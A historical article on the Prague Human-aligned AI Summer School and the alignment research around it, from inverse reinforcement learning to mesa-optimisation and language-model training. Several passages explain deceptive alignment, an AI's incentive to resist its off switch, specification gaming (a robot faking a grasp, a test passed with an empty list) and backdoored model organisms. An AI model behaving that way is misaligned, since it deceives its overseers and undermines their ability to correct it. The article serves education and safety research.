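# The second Human-aligned AI Summer School, Prague, 2019

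## 2017 to 2018: how the school began and what its first year taught

The second Human-aligned AI Summer School was a short technical school on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It took place in Prague in the summer of 2019, a year after the first school and three years before the third.

The idea came from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), a Prague group founded in 2016. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out where money or effort does the most good. Groups in Britain and the United States often encouraged members to take well-paid jobs and donate. CZEA thought this made little sense in a country where a very good mathematician with a doctorate might earn 800 euros a month. It turned instead to research and events, which low wages made cheap.

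CZEA first planned an AI safety workshop for the summer of 2017. It wanted a university setting, with some speakers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and others on nearer problems in machine learning. Senior academics were interested but too busy to act as partners. CZEA had also been talking with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches methods of reasoning, about bringing its workshops to Europe. They agreed to hold one in Prague, and CZEA worked on that instead. Two workshops with 60 participants followed, which gave CZEA a team that had run an international event. A donor then paid for a full-time coordinator.

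CZEA brought back the AI project in its 2018 strategy as a "Summer School of AGI Safety", probably the group's biggest research initiative of the year. The field was so young that most beginners had to teach themselves without textbooks, and CZEA wanted to speed up people who already had a quantitative education in mathematics, computer science or philosophy. It also argued that Prague suited such events because venues cost much less than in Berlin or London (it gave no figures), many British airports had flights there, and much of Germany was four to five hours away by road. CZEA estimated that carrying out all its projects in full that year, including the school, would cost 500,000 Czech crowns. It expected the school's success to depend on funding and on how much time members could give.

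### A school of lectures

The first school ran from 2 to 5 August 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that its researcher Daniel Filan spoke there to about 30 students and sat on a panel. A participant's travel diary, *EA Tourism*, names "EA Prague" as the organiser. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on boundedly rational agents, also lists the school among personal projects. Not everyone came because they were worried about AI. In *Building AI Safely*, an interview from before the school, a developer of machine-learning software said the dates fitted in with another trip and claimed to have no fear of strong AI.

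Most of what survives about the teaching comes from *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* (Trazzi, 2018), a participant's summary of about 15 hours of talks, written from memory within days of the event. Trazzi warns that the summary is incomplete and leaves out some talks. Filan gave feedback on it, which is some reason to trust the parts about Filan's own lectures.

A comment under the summary explains the format. Its writer was probably an organiser, since they mention what "we" might try in future, and they wanted to avoid confusion with AI Safety Camp, which was coming to Prague that October with many of the same people. The school followed the format of an academic summer school, with talks by senior researchers, coffee breaks and social events, but little time for participants' own research. The camp focused on participants' research instead, and it had no university behind it, which implies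 that the school had one.

According to the camp's announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, groups of three to five would study online for seven weeks and then spend ten days together on a tightly defined project, aiming to publish a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. This format could help someone who already had a research question, but the beginners described in CZEA's strategy had no teachers and needed lectures first.

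### Value learning

Filan lectured on value learning, which means using people's behaviour or judgements to infer what they want, so that an AI can act on it. Trazzi's notes include a distinction made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ambitious value learning tries to capture a person's preferences over long-term outcomes, while narrow value learning tries to capture only the subgoals and instrumental values that the person has along the way.

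The main technique was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, which is a rule for scoring what happens. IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so an IRL method needs some principle for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person might do.

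Bayesian IRL begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R and updates it on the behaviour:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The middle term takes the most computation. To calculate how likely some behaviour would be if R were the person's true reward, the algorithm has to work out what good behaviour under R looks like. It does this by solving a Markov decision process, a model of a task made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Searching through thousands of candidate rewards means solving thousands of these processes, and Trazzi noted that the method does not work in practice for this reason.

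Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a particular shape for human behaviour. Let τ be a trajectory, one whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) its total reward. Then

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

If one route to work has a reward of 3 and the only other route a reward of 2, the model predicts that the person takes the better one about 73% of the time. This calculation applies when actions have certain outcomes; otherwise, it also multiplies in the probabilities of the random events. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of driving or number of turns. Of all the distributions that match the average features of the observed behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The algorithm raises a feature's weight when the person's trajectories show more of that feature than the model's do, and lowers it when they show less. It still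 has to plan at each step, but it moves towards a single estimate instead of computing a whole posterior. Trazzi gives the related explanation that it performs better because the integrals involved are easier to approximate.

Filan also covered reasons not to pursue value learning. It was still inefficient, the true reward might lie outside the set of candidates, and other problems might be more urgent. Real behaviour also does not come divided into actions; for example, it is unclear what counts as one action in a football match. The most far-reaching objection was that the inferred reward depends heavily on a model of human rationality. Someone who takes the slow route may like the view or may not know the fast one, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

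Standard IRL also assumes that the AI just watches the person, though people who know that a machine is learning from them often act differently, for example by slowing down. Cooperative IRL models this as a game with two players. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the AI starts with a prior over the possibilities. Suppose a person likes apples and pears equally and stands next to the apples. Acting alone, the person takes an apple, and an observer learns nothing about pears. In the game, the AI will act on whatever it has learned, and its mistakes hurt the human too. The human can then do better by walking over to pick up a pear as well, which would be a poor move on its own but teaches the AI about pears. The AI should in turn interpret the human's moves as teaching.

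The off-switch game applies similar reasoning to shutdown. Suppose the AI thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, and so does switching itself off. If it waits, a human who knows the plan's value will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5. This advantage disappears once the AI is sure of the plan's value, and it shrinks if the human often makes the wrong choice.

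### Agent foundations

Value learning assumes that a person's beliefs and desires can be told apart. Abram Demski came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group working on agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to reason, decide and hold goals). Demski gave a first talk on a framework in which beliefs and desires are less clearly separated. The talk followed Demski's post "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex" and was about choosing between two sets of axioms for decision theory.

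Savage's axioms separate states of the world from the outcomes a person cares about, and under them a person's preferences determine a single set of probabilities. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assign both probability and value to propositions such as "it rains", and under them the same preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities. For example, one agent might give two exclusive possibilities, A and B, probability 0.5 each and values of 1 and −1. Another might give A probability 0.75 and value 2/3, and B probability 0.25 and value −2. For both agents the average value is 0, with A above it and B below, so their preferences are identical even though their probabilities differ.

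The audience may not have understood much of this. Several listeners, including Trazzi, were confused by what the notes call a "magic correlation" between probabilities and expected utility, and asked Demski what the talk had meant. Trazzi's best guess was that the result challenges agent designs that rely on Bayesian updating, since the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms can serve as a foundation for it.

Demski's second talk was more general and covered several problems for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about and smaller than that world. One was naturalised induction, the question of how such an agent can learn about a world that contains its own reasoning.

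### Bounded rationality

An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour has to allow for the limits under which they act. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on information and computation, and Daniel Braun presented a theory that quantifies it. The theory starts by measuring the information processing needed to narrow a reference set of options to a smaller target set. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one takes three bits, one for each halving.

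*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the resulting agent as one that begins with prior choice probabilities, its habits before any deliberation, and changes them to gain utility at a cost in information. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the quantity to maximise:

expected utility − (1/β) × KL(P‖q)

Here q is the prior, P the agent's final choice probabilities, and KL(P‖q) the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/q) under P, which is zero if the agent sticks to its habits and grows as it departs from them. The number β sets the exchange rate: the higher it is, the less each unit of deliberation costs. The best P has a simple form:

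P(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(β × U(a))

An agent with a uniform prior chooses between two options with utilities 1 and 0. At β = 0 it cannot deliberate and picks the better option half the time. It picks that option with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. At β = 1, the mixed choice is better than always taking the better option because certainty requires more deliberation. Certainty gives a utility of 1 minus a deliberation penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), for a net 0.31. The mixed choice gives an expected utility of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, for a net 0.62.

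The 0.73 matches the figure for the two routes to work because maximum-entropy IRL, in a deterministic world, amounts to assuming that the person has a uniform prior and β = 1. If habit instead gives the better option a prior probability of only 10%, a person with β = 1 chooses the worse option 77% of the time, and an observer who assumed a uniform prior would get the person's preferences backwards. At β = 5, the person chooses the better option 94% of the time.

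Filan added that people depart even from this model, at least in its simple form, because they plan hierarchically. They decide to go to the station before thinking about which foot to put forward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning represents going to the station as an "option", a course of action lasting several steps that the planner treats as a single choice. The usual equations for computing values also apply to options.

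### Side effects

Filan had also described inverse reward design, in which the AI treats the designer's written reward function as evidence about the intended one. A risk-averse AI then avoids situations that the designer probably never thought about. But the method assumes that the written reward is correct for the environment in which the AI trained. That assumption is false if the designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room during training and forgets about the vase in its path.

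Victoria Krakovna, of the AI company DeepMind, lectured on penalties that would protect the vase without anyone having to list it. The lecture was based on *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which had appeared that June. The method subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline. An outright ban on irreversible acts would be too rigid, because a robot that may never break anything cannot make an omelette. With a penalty, the robot can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but it has no incentive to break the vase just to save a few seconds by walking through it.

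If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including changes it did not cause, such as a person eating sushi. An inaction baseline, the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing, avoids this problem but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a penalty for any difference from the baseline counts the rescued vase as a side effect. The best policy is then to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

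Relative reachability penalises only lost possibilities. For every state s, it asks how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline and from where things now stand, and adds up the losses:

penalty = Σ max(C(baseline; s) − C(current; s), 0)

In the simplest version, C is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it cannot. Once the vase is rescued, the agent could still break it, so it can still reach every state reachable from the baseline. The penalty is therefore zero, and the agent would gain nothing by smashing the vase. Breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived incurs a penalty, because the agent can no longer reach the states in which the vase is whole. The penalty also grows with further damage. With two vases there are four possible states, and breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach. Breaking the second puts a third out of reach, so an agent that has broken one still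 has a reason to spare the other.

The 2018 paper tested this in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. Relative reachability was the only penalty tried that produced the desired behaviour in all of them. A later version of the paper reports an exception when C gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. The rescued vase then incurs a small penalty, because breaking it would now take a few extra steps. With this discounted penalty and the inaction baseline, agents again put the vase back on the belt.

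Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by changing the baseline. They compared each step with what would have happened if the agent had paused at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, pausing leaves it safe. But when the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any given moment means a crash, so this baseline fails to penalize the agent for spilling coffee on the seats.

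Trazzi's notes list as open questions which baseline to choose and whether the approach could work for AGI. Applying it to AGI was difficult partly because the exact measure compares every pair of states, which becomes intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. The idea stayed in use. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, puts relative reachability in the same family as attainable utility, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a chosen set of other goals. In the review's definitions, attainable utility counts both gains and losses, while relative reachability counts only losses.

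## July 2019: the second school, and research on its main subjects at the time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues scheduled the second school for 25 to 28 July 2019 in Prague and took applications until 15 June. Like the first, it was to run from Thursday to Sunday. Its announced focus was "optimization and decision-making". Optimisation means searching for options that score well by some measure, and decision-making here includes the theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Much of the first school's teaching would also have fitted this theme, including Braun's lectures on bounded rationality and Demski's on axioms for decision theory, so the theme alone is not evidence of a new direction.

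*Epistea Summer Experiment* (2019) advertised a week-long workshop in Loutí, in the countryside near Prague, beginning on the afternoon of 28 July. The workshop cost 600 euros and was about group rationality, meaning how people can form accurate beliefs and act on them together. Its organisers chose the dates so that participants in the summer school could stay on for it.

CZEA (2020) listed the school among its past projects but gave no dates, so it is unclear whether CZEA was involved in 2019. The school's overlap with AI Safety Camp confused at least one funder. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), a report on 13 grants, the fund manager Oliver Habryka explained a $41,000 grant to the camp and added that some of the feedback behind the decision had turned out to be about the summer school. The report does not include the feedback or the year it referred to. The school was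 not among the 13 grantees.

No programme, speaker list, venue, attendance figure or budget for 2019 appears to be public, and nobody seems to have written up the lectures as Trazzi did the year before, so their content is unknown. The research available at the time is well documented, and two areas of it, value learning and agent foundations, are close to the announced theme. That research is useful context, but there is no evidence that any particular paper was discussed at the school.

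### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A local reading list on value learning dates from three months before the school. *Deep Learning Seminar, Summer 2018/19* (2019) is the schedule of a reading group at Charles University's Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics (ÚFAL). Tomáš Gavenčiak was due to speak there on 23 April, in a term mostly about subjects such as training algorithms and computer vision. The talk did not take place, but Gavenčiak sent the group the reading list.

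The list includes examples of the problem that value learning is meant to solve. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which evolutionary algorithms met a stated goal in unwanted ways. For example, the researcher Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on speed, hoping they would evolve ways to walk. Some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. Another algorithm had to repair a faulty sorting program, but the test checked only whether the output was in order. The algorithm produced a program that passed by returning an empty list, which always counts as in order.

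Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng suggested a way to avoid writing the score by hand in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004), also on the list. Their method describes each state s by numerical features φ(s), such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane. A policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, then has "feature expectations", the average total of each feature over time:

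μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later moments count for less. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), then the value of a policy is w·μ(π). Suppose that the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, and that the vector of weights has length at most 1. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The learner does at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are. For example, if the expert's feature expectations are (4, 2) and the learner's are (3.9, 2.1), the distance between them is 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the learner scores 0.02 higher than the expert. In the worst case, where the first feature is good and the second is equally bad, the learner scores 0.14 lower.

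To reach such a match, the algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection and repeats until the margin is below ε. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned several styles of driving, including that of a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

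Feature matching lets the learner do well despite the ambiguity of IRL, because it doesn't need to identify the true reward. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. If the car moves to a country where people drive on the left, it matters whether the expert liked the right-hand lane or was obeying the law. A learner that only matches the expert also has no way to do better than the expert.

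Some tasks are too difficult for a person to demonstrate. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of clips lasting a second or two. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on that reward. The robot's new attempts supplied more clips to compare. The backflip took fewer than 1,000 comparisons, according to the notes on ÚFAL's page.

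The network assumes that people choose between clips according to the rewards summed over each clip, R₁ and R₂:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the first clip's rewards sum to 3 and the second's to 1, the probability that the person picks the first is 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same formula for a choice between two routes. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the rewards to make that answer more probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84 and limits the effect of a careless answer.

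The comparisons had to continue during training. When the team collected them only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A more serious weakness is that people can judge only what they see. In another of the team's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

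### Why behaviour is not enough

Both methods rely on a model of human rationality, which Filan had pointed out as a weakness at the first school. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without such a model. They represented a person as a reward function R and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour.

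Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee every morning. Tea may have a reward of 1 and coffee a reward of 0, with a planner that maximises reward. Or tea may have a reward of −1 and coffee a reward of 0, with a planner that minimises reward. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so both explanations predict the same choices in every situation, and more observation cannot show which is correct. A planner that always picks tea regardless of reward fits just as well, with any reward function.

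Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R takes very little extra description, so neither explanation is much simpler. They also argued that the true account of a person, including their biases and lapses, is probably more complicated than these degenerate ones. An AI that only imitates people can ignore the problem, because the explanations all predict the same behaviour. But an AI that tries to do better than people at getting what they want needs the right reward, because with the wrong one it might try to stop the tea drinker from getting tea.

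The solution is to add assumptions about how people reason, which raises the question of how many are needed. Rohin Shah and colleagues at CHAI tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn a person's biases from data. In one version, the network first learned the biases from tasks where the person's reward was already known, then applied them to new tasks. In the other, it started as a near-optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusted the planner and the reward together. This starting point makes the algorithm unlikely to end up with a planner that minimises reward.

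The demonstrators were simulated agents in gridworlds, with built-in biases such as short-sightedness. Learning the bias could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates good planning, and using one in place of an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

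This work was very recent when the school met. The EA Newsletter (2019) of 11 July reported that CHAI researchers had presented it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Shah had just summarized the work and discussed its implications on the Alignment Forum, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”* (2019).

### Embedded agency

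The main recent work on agent foundations was *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in late 2018. Demski had lectured on some of the same problems at the first school. Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and affects it only by pressing buttons. An embedded agent is instead part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant grouped the resulting problems into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

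In decision theory, an agent may go wrong because it knows too much about itself. Suppose an agent that knows its own program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10" and acts on what it finds. But in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5 and so make the statement true. Such a proof can exist because the agent can show that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, this is enough to prove the statement.

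The problem of embedded world-models arises because an agent is smaller than the world it has to model. Bayesian learning works well if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but this agent cannot hold a complete description of the world, so all its hypotheses may be false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the agent is 98% sure of the 60% hypothesis, even though it is false. If the flips continue for long enough, the agent will at some point be just as sure of the 40% hypothesis.

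Robust delegation concerns agents that pass their goals on to a successor, which may be more capable than they are. People who build an advanced AI are in this position. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when someone selects for it. If a plan's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, then a plan that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. The expected shortfall grows with the score, so a more powerful search for high-scoring plans finds ones that fall further short on average.

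Gavenčiak's list includes a 90-minute talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, which uses an off switch to show that even a simple instruction can be hard to delegate. If an AI expects to achieve more while running, it has a reason to stop people from using the switch. If its designers add a large reward for being off, it has a reason to get itself switched off. If they make the rewards for running and being off exactly equal, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working. The off-switch game from the 2018 lectures avoids these problems because the AI is unsure what people want.

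In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy studied delegation in the other direction, with an AI that can hand decisions to an adviser. The paper deals with worlds that contain traps, states that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. The measure of success is regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. If the best policy earns 2 per step and doing nothing earns 0, an agent that does nothing has a regret of 2T after T steps. Exploring could be as bad, because the agent might fall into a trap. So no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T in every such world.

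Kosoy proved that an agent can achieve this with help from an adviser who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The second condition is needed because an adviser who never did anything would also avoid traps, but the agent would learn nothing about how to earn more. A human adviser could not be relied on to meet either condition, so the theorem is still far from a practical system.

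### Mesa-optimisation

Subsystem alignment is about agents whose parts pursue different goals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, analysed an important case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which MIRI released in June 2019. Training searches through possible settings of a model's parameters for ones that score well on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if the resulting model also searched, comparing possible plans by a goal of its own, which they called mesa-optimisation. Their main analogy was evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced humans, who make plans for other reasons and use contraception.

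If training can produce such a model, choosing a good objective is not enough. Hubinger and colleagues used "outer alignment" for the match between the training objective and what people want, which is what value learning addresses. "Inner alignment" is the match between the training objective and the model's own goal. Training adjusts a model according to its behaviour, so a wrong goal can survive if it leads to the right behaviour during training. For example, if every training maze has a red door at the exit, a model that aims for the exit and a model that aims for red doors get the same score. In a new maze with the red door somewhere else, the second model will plan an efficient route to the door instead of the exit. This is potentially more dangerous than an ordinary failure to learn, because the model is still skilled at mazes.

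Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimisation more likely when a model has to handle many different tasks, since one general search procedure can replace many separate rules. They also thought it more likely when training favours simple models. They thought it less likely when the model's computing time is limited, because search is slow, or when designers build a search procedure into the system by hand, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing programs, because the learned part then has less need to do its own search.

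The case that worried them most was deceptive alignment. Suppose a model's goal is to reach door A, but its trainers reward it for reaching door B, and it has one training run before 100 runs in use. If it goes to A in training, it reaches its goal once, and the trainers then change it to go to B. If it goes to B instead, it keeps its goal and can reach A in all 100 later runs. This reasoning works only if the model's goal extends to later runs, it knows that training could change it, and it expects training to end. Under those conditions, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of a good goal.

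In 2019 this argument was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues had no experiment that produced a deceptive model, and they did not claim that existing systems were mesa-optimisers. Under their definition, a mesa-optimiser must contain a search process and some representation of a goal. A network might instead behave well by using many heuristics, and it would then be hard to say what its goal was, or whether it had one.

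In August 2019, Habryka, writing for the Long-Term Future Fund, called the paper probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment of the previous 12 months, after *Embedded Agency*. It had helped Habryka see where the optimisation takes place in a system like AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs. Habryka was explaining the case for a $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse, one of the paper's co-authors, but also reported that other respected researchers had praised the paper. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) still included the paper's idea, mesa-optimisation, among the classical arguments for AI risk that the school's organisers planned to re-examine.

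## Since 2019: the break, the return in 2022 and how the programme changed

The AI Safety Research Program (AISRP), another programme for new alignment researchers, began in October 2019, less than three months after the second school. CZEA lists both AISRP and the summer school among its past projects.

Applicants to the AI Safety Research Program (AISRP) had to write a research proposal. According to the program's *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied and 20 got a place. They spent two weeks commenting on each other's ideas online, then met for five days at a farm near Oxford, where ten senior researchers gave talks and feedback. By the end of the workshop, the participants had formed six teams. Each team had two weeks to finish its proposal and ten weeks to work on it remotely. The teams then drafted technical reports at an eight-day retreat near Prague and had three more weeks to finalise them.

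AISRP participants spent most of the programme's roughly 19 weeks on their own projects, whereas people at a school of lectures spend a few days learning about other people's research. The format was closer to that of AI Safety Camp, but the camp's teams worked online first and met at the end. AISRP's teams formed in person, after senior researchers had commented on their ideas, so they could drop a bad project before spending ten weeks on it. The programme ended in March 2020. CZEA's list is the only known connection between AISRP and the 2019 school, and there is no evidence that one recruited for the other.

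### The break and the return

There was no summer school in 2020 or 2021. The organisers do not seem to have given a reason, but the gap coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which interrupted other events in Prague. A summer school on multi-robot systems skipped a year because of the pandemic and an amateur robot competition skipped two, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25* (June 2022), published by an organisation that promotes AI in Prague. Money may have played a part. In a 2020 appeal for donations, CZEA called the year difficult for everyone, "especially financially". It planned to use extra donations mainly for new projects that did not yet qualify for grants, so an established school was unlikely to benefit much.

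The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the third school. *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $110,000 for Tomáš Gavenčiak, who had compiled the 2019 reading list on value learning. The fund approved the grant in March 2022 for a four-day school with 150 participants, or about $730 each. The planned number was five times the number of students reported at the first school, though attendance may have differed. By comparison, CZEA's 2018 estimate for all its projects that year was equivalent to roughly $23,000.

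By this time, new researchers also had more ways to start in alignment research. In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs them with mentors. The mentors included Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, recalled that junior researchers had very few opportunities to try alignment research when MATS began. As such programmes grew, a summer school had less need to provide research training as well as lectures.

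The third school's dates were 4 to 7 August 2022. An undated event listing gives the venue as the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University. The listing is probably for the same year, because it has the same invitation to other disciplines. It recommends that participants already understand basic ideas in alignment, such as specification gaming and instrumental goals. Specification gaming means meeting a stated goal in an unwanted way, as the simulated creatures did when they fell over instead of walking. Instrumental goals are useful for reaching other goals; for example, an AI may try to stay switched on so that it can finish a task. Unlike in 2018, the organisers apparently thought newcomers could learn the basics elsewhere.

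They also invited people from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. The field was already using ideas from all three. Hubinger and colleagues had compared training to evolution, and behavioural economists study the biases that value learning must allow for. Statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, has a formula for how likely a system at a given temperature is to be in a given state. Daniel Braun's formula for a bounded agent's choices, from the first school, has the same form when the prior is uniform, with utility in place of negative energy and β in place of the inverse of temperature. A hot system moves almost at random between its states, much as an agent with a low β chooses almost at random between its options.

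The organisers scheduled the fourth school for 17 to 20 July 2024, the fifth for 22 to 25 July 2025 and the sixth for 13 to 16 July 2026. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) listed ten confirmed speakers, including Jan Kulveit, one of the organisers in 2019, and Hubinger, who now worked at the AI company Anthropic and was due to speak remotely. Filan, Demski, Braun and Krakovna, who had lectured in 2018, were not on the list. In late June the school still had places and some money to support participants, and the organisers were looking for people with a strong technical background who were new to alignment. When they opened applications for 2026, they had not yet confirmed that year's speakers.

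Throughout these years, the organisers described the school in much the same way. It would teach approaches and frameworks more than the latest results, through lectures, small workshops and panels. Participants also had time to discuss possible projects, though not to carry them out.

### Training language models

The subjects changed more than the format. By 2024, alignment researchers were working mainly on large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks. The topics announced for 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not include inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique in the 2018 lectures on value learning. But the 2024 programme included two methods that learn from people's judgements.

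Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies to written answers the method that Paul Christiano's team had used to teach a simulated robot a backflip. People compare answers to the same prompt instead of video clips, and a network again learns a reward R from their choices. If the training goes too far, the model may find strange answers that the network scores highly but people would dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

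expected reward − (1/β) × KL(P‖q)

Here q is the original model's probability for each possible answer, and P is the trained model's. Braun's bounded agent maximises the same quantity, with utility in place of reward. In Braun's theory the penalty represents the effort of deliberation, while in RLHF it limits the damage from mistakes in the learned reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same mathematics in reverse. The best P is proportional to q(a) × exp(β × R(a)). Rearranging this gives the reward for which a given model would be the best one:

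R(a) = (1/β) × log(P(a)/q(a)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when developers compare two answers. They can then train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The difference in reward is log 4, so the predicted rate at which people prefer the first answer is 80%. If they prefer it 90% of the time, training will increase the difference.

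Both methods depend on what people can judge. Like the robot that only appeared to grasp an object, a language model can learn to write answers that only look correct. The 2024 programme covered both the methods and their shortcomings.

The 2026 programme covered more of how companies turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. It included mid-training, in which the model learns from more carefully selected data after its main training on text, and post-training, which follows and includes methods such as RLHF. Character training, a form of post-training, aims to give a model stable traits, such as honesty, that also guide it in situations its developers did not foresee. For example, developers can describe the traits they want, have the model rank its own answers by how well they match those traits, and train it on the rankings.

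Another form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's work, for example by running its code against tests. The program can check far more answers than people could, and a persuasive explanation will not make it accept a wrong number. But the check can be incomplete, like the sorting test that accepted an empty list, and a language model that writes code may find similar ways to pass its tests.

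### Testing models and looking inside them

The 2024 programme included evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside it. Both can help researchers find out what a model has learned. In the mazes with a red door at the exit, good performance in training does not reveal whether the model is aiming for the door or the exit. To evaluate the model, researchers could move the door and watch where the model goes. They could also use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, to look for a signal that tracks the door, then change that signal to see if the route changes.

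Evaluations are less reliable if a model can recognise them, because a deceptively aligned model would behave well whenever it thought its trainers were watching. Interpretability could help because it does not rely on the model's behaviour to reveal its goal. But researchers would need to know which internal signals represent a goal, and they might miss some.

The 2025 programme added model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Researchers can then study the flaw under controlled conditions and test possible fixes, as biologists do with laboratory mice. For example, they might train a model to write unsafe code only when a prompt contains a certain date, then ask another team, who don't know about the date, to find the flaw. Researchers can use a model organism to test whether a method would detect deception, but not to learn how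 often ordinary training would produce such a flaw, because they put it there on purpose.

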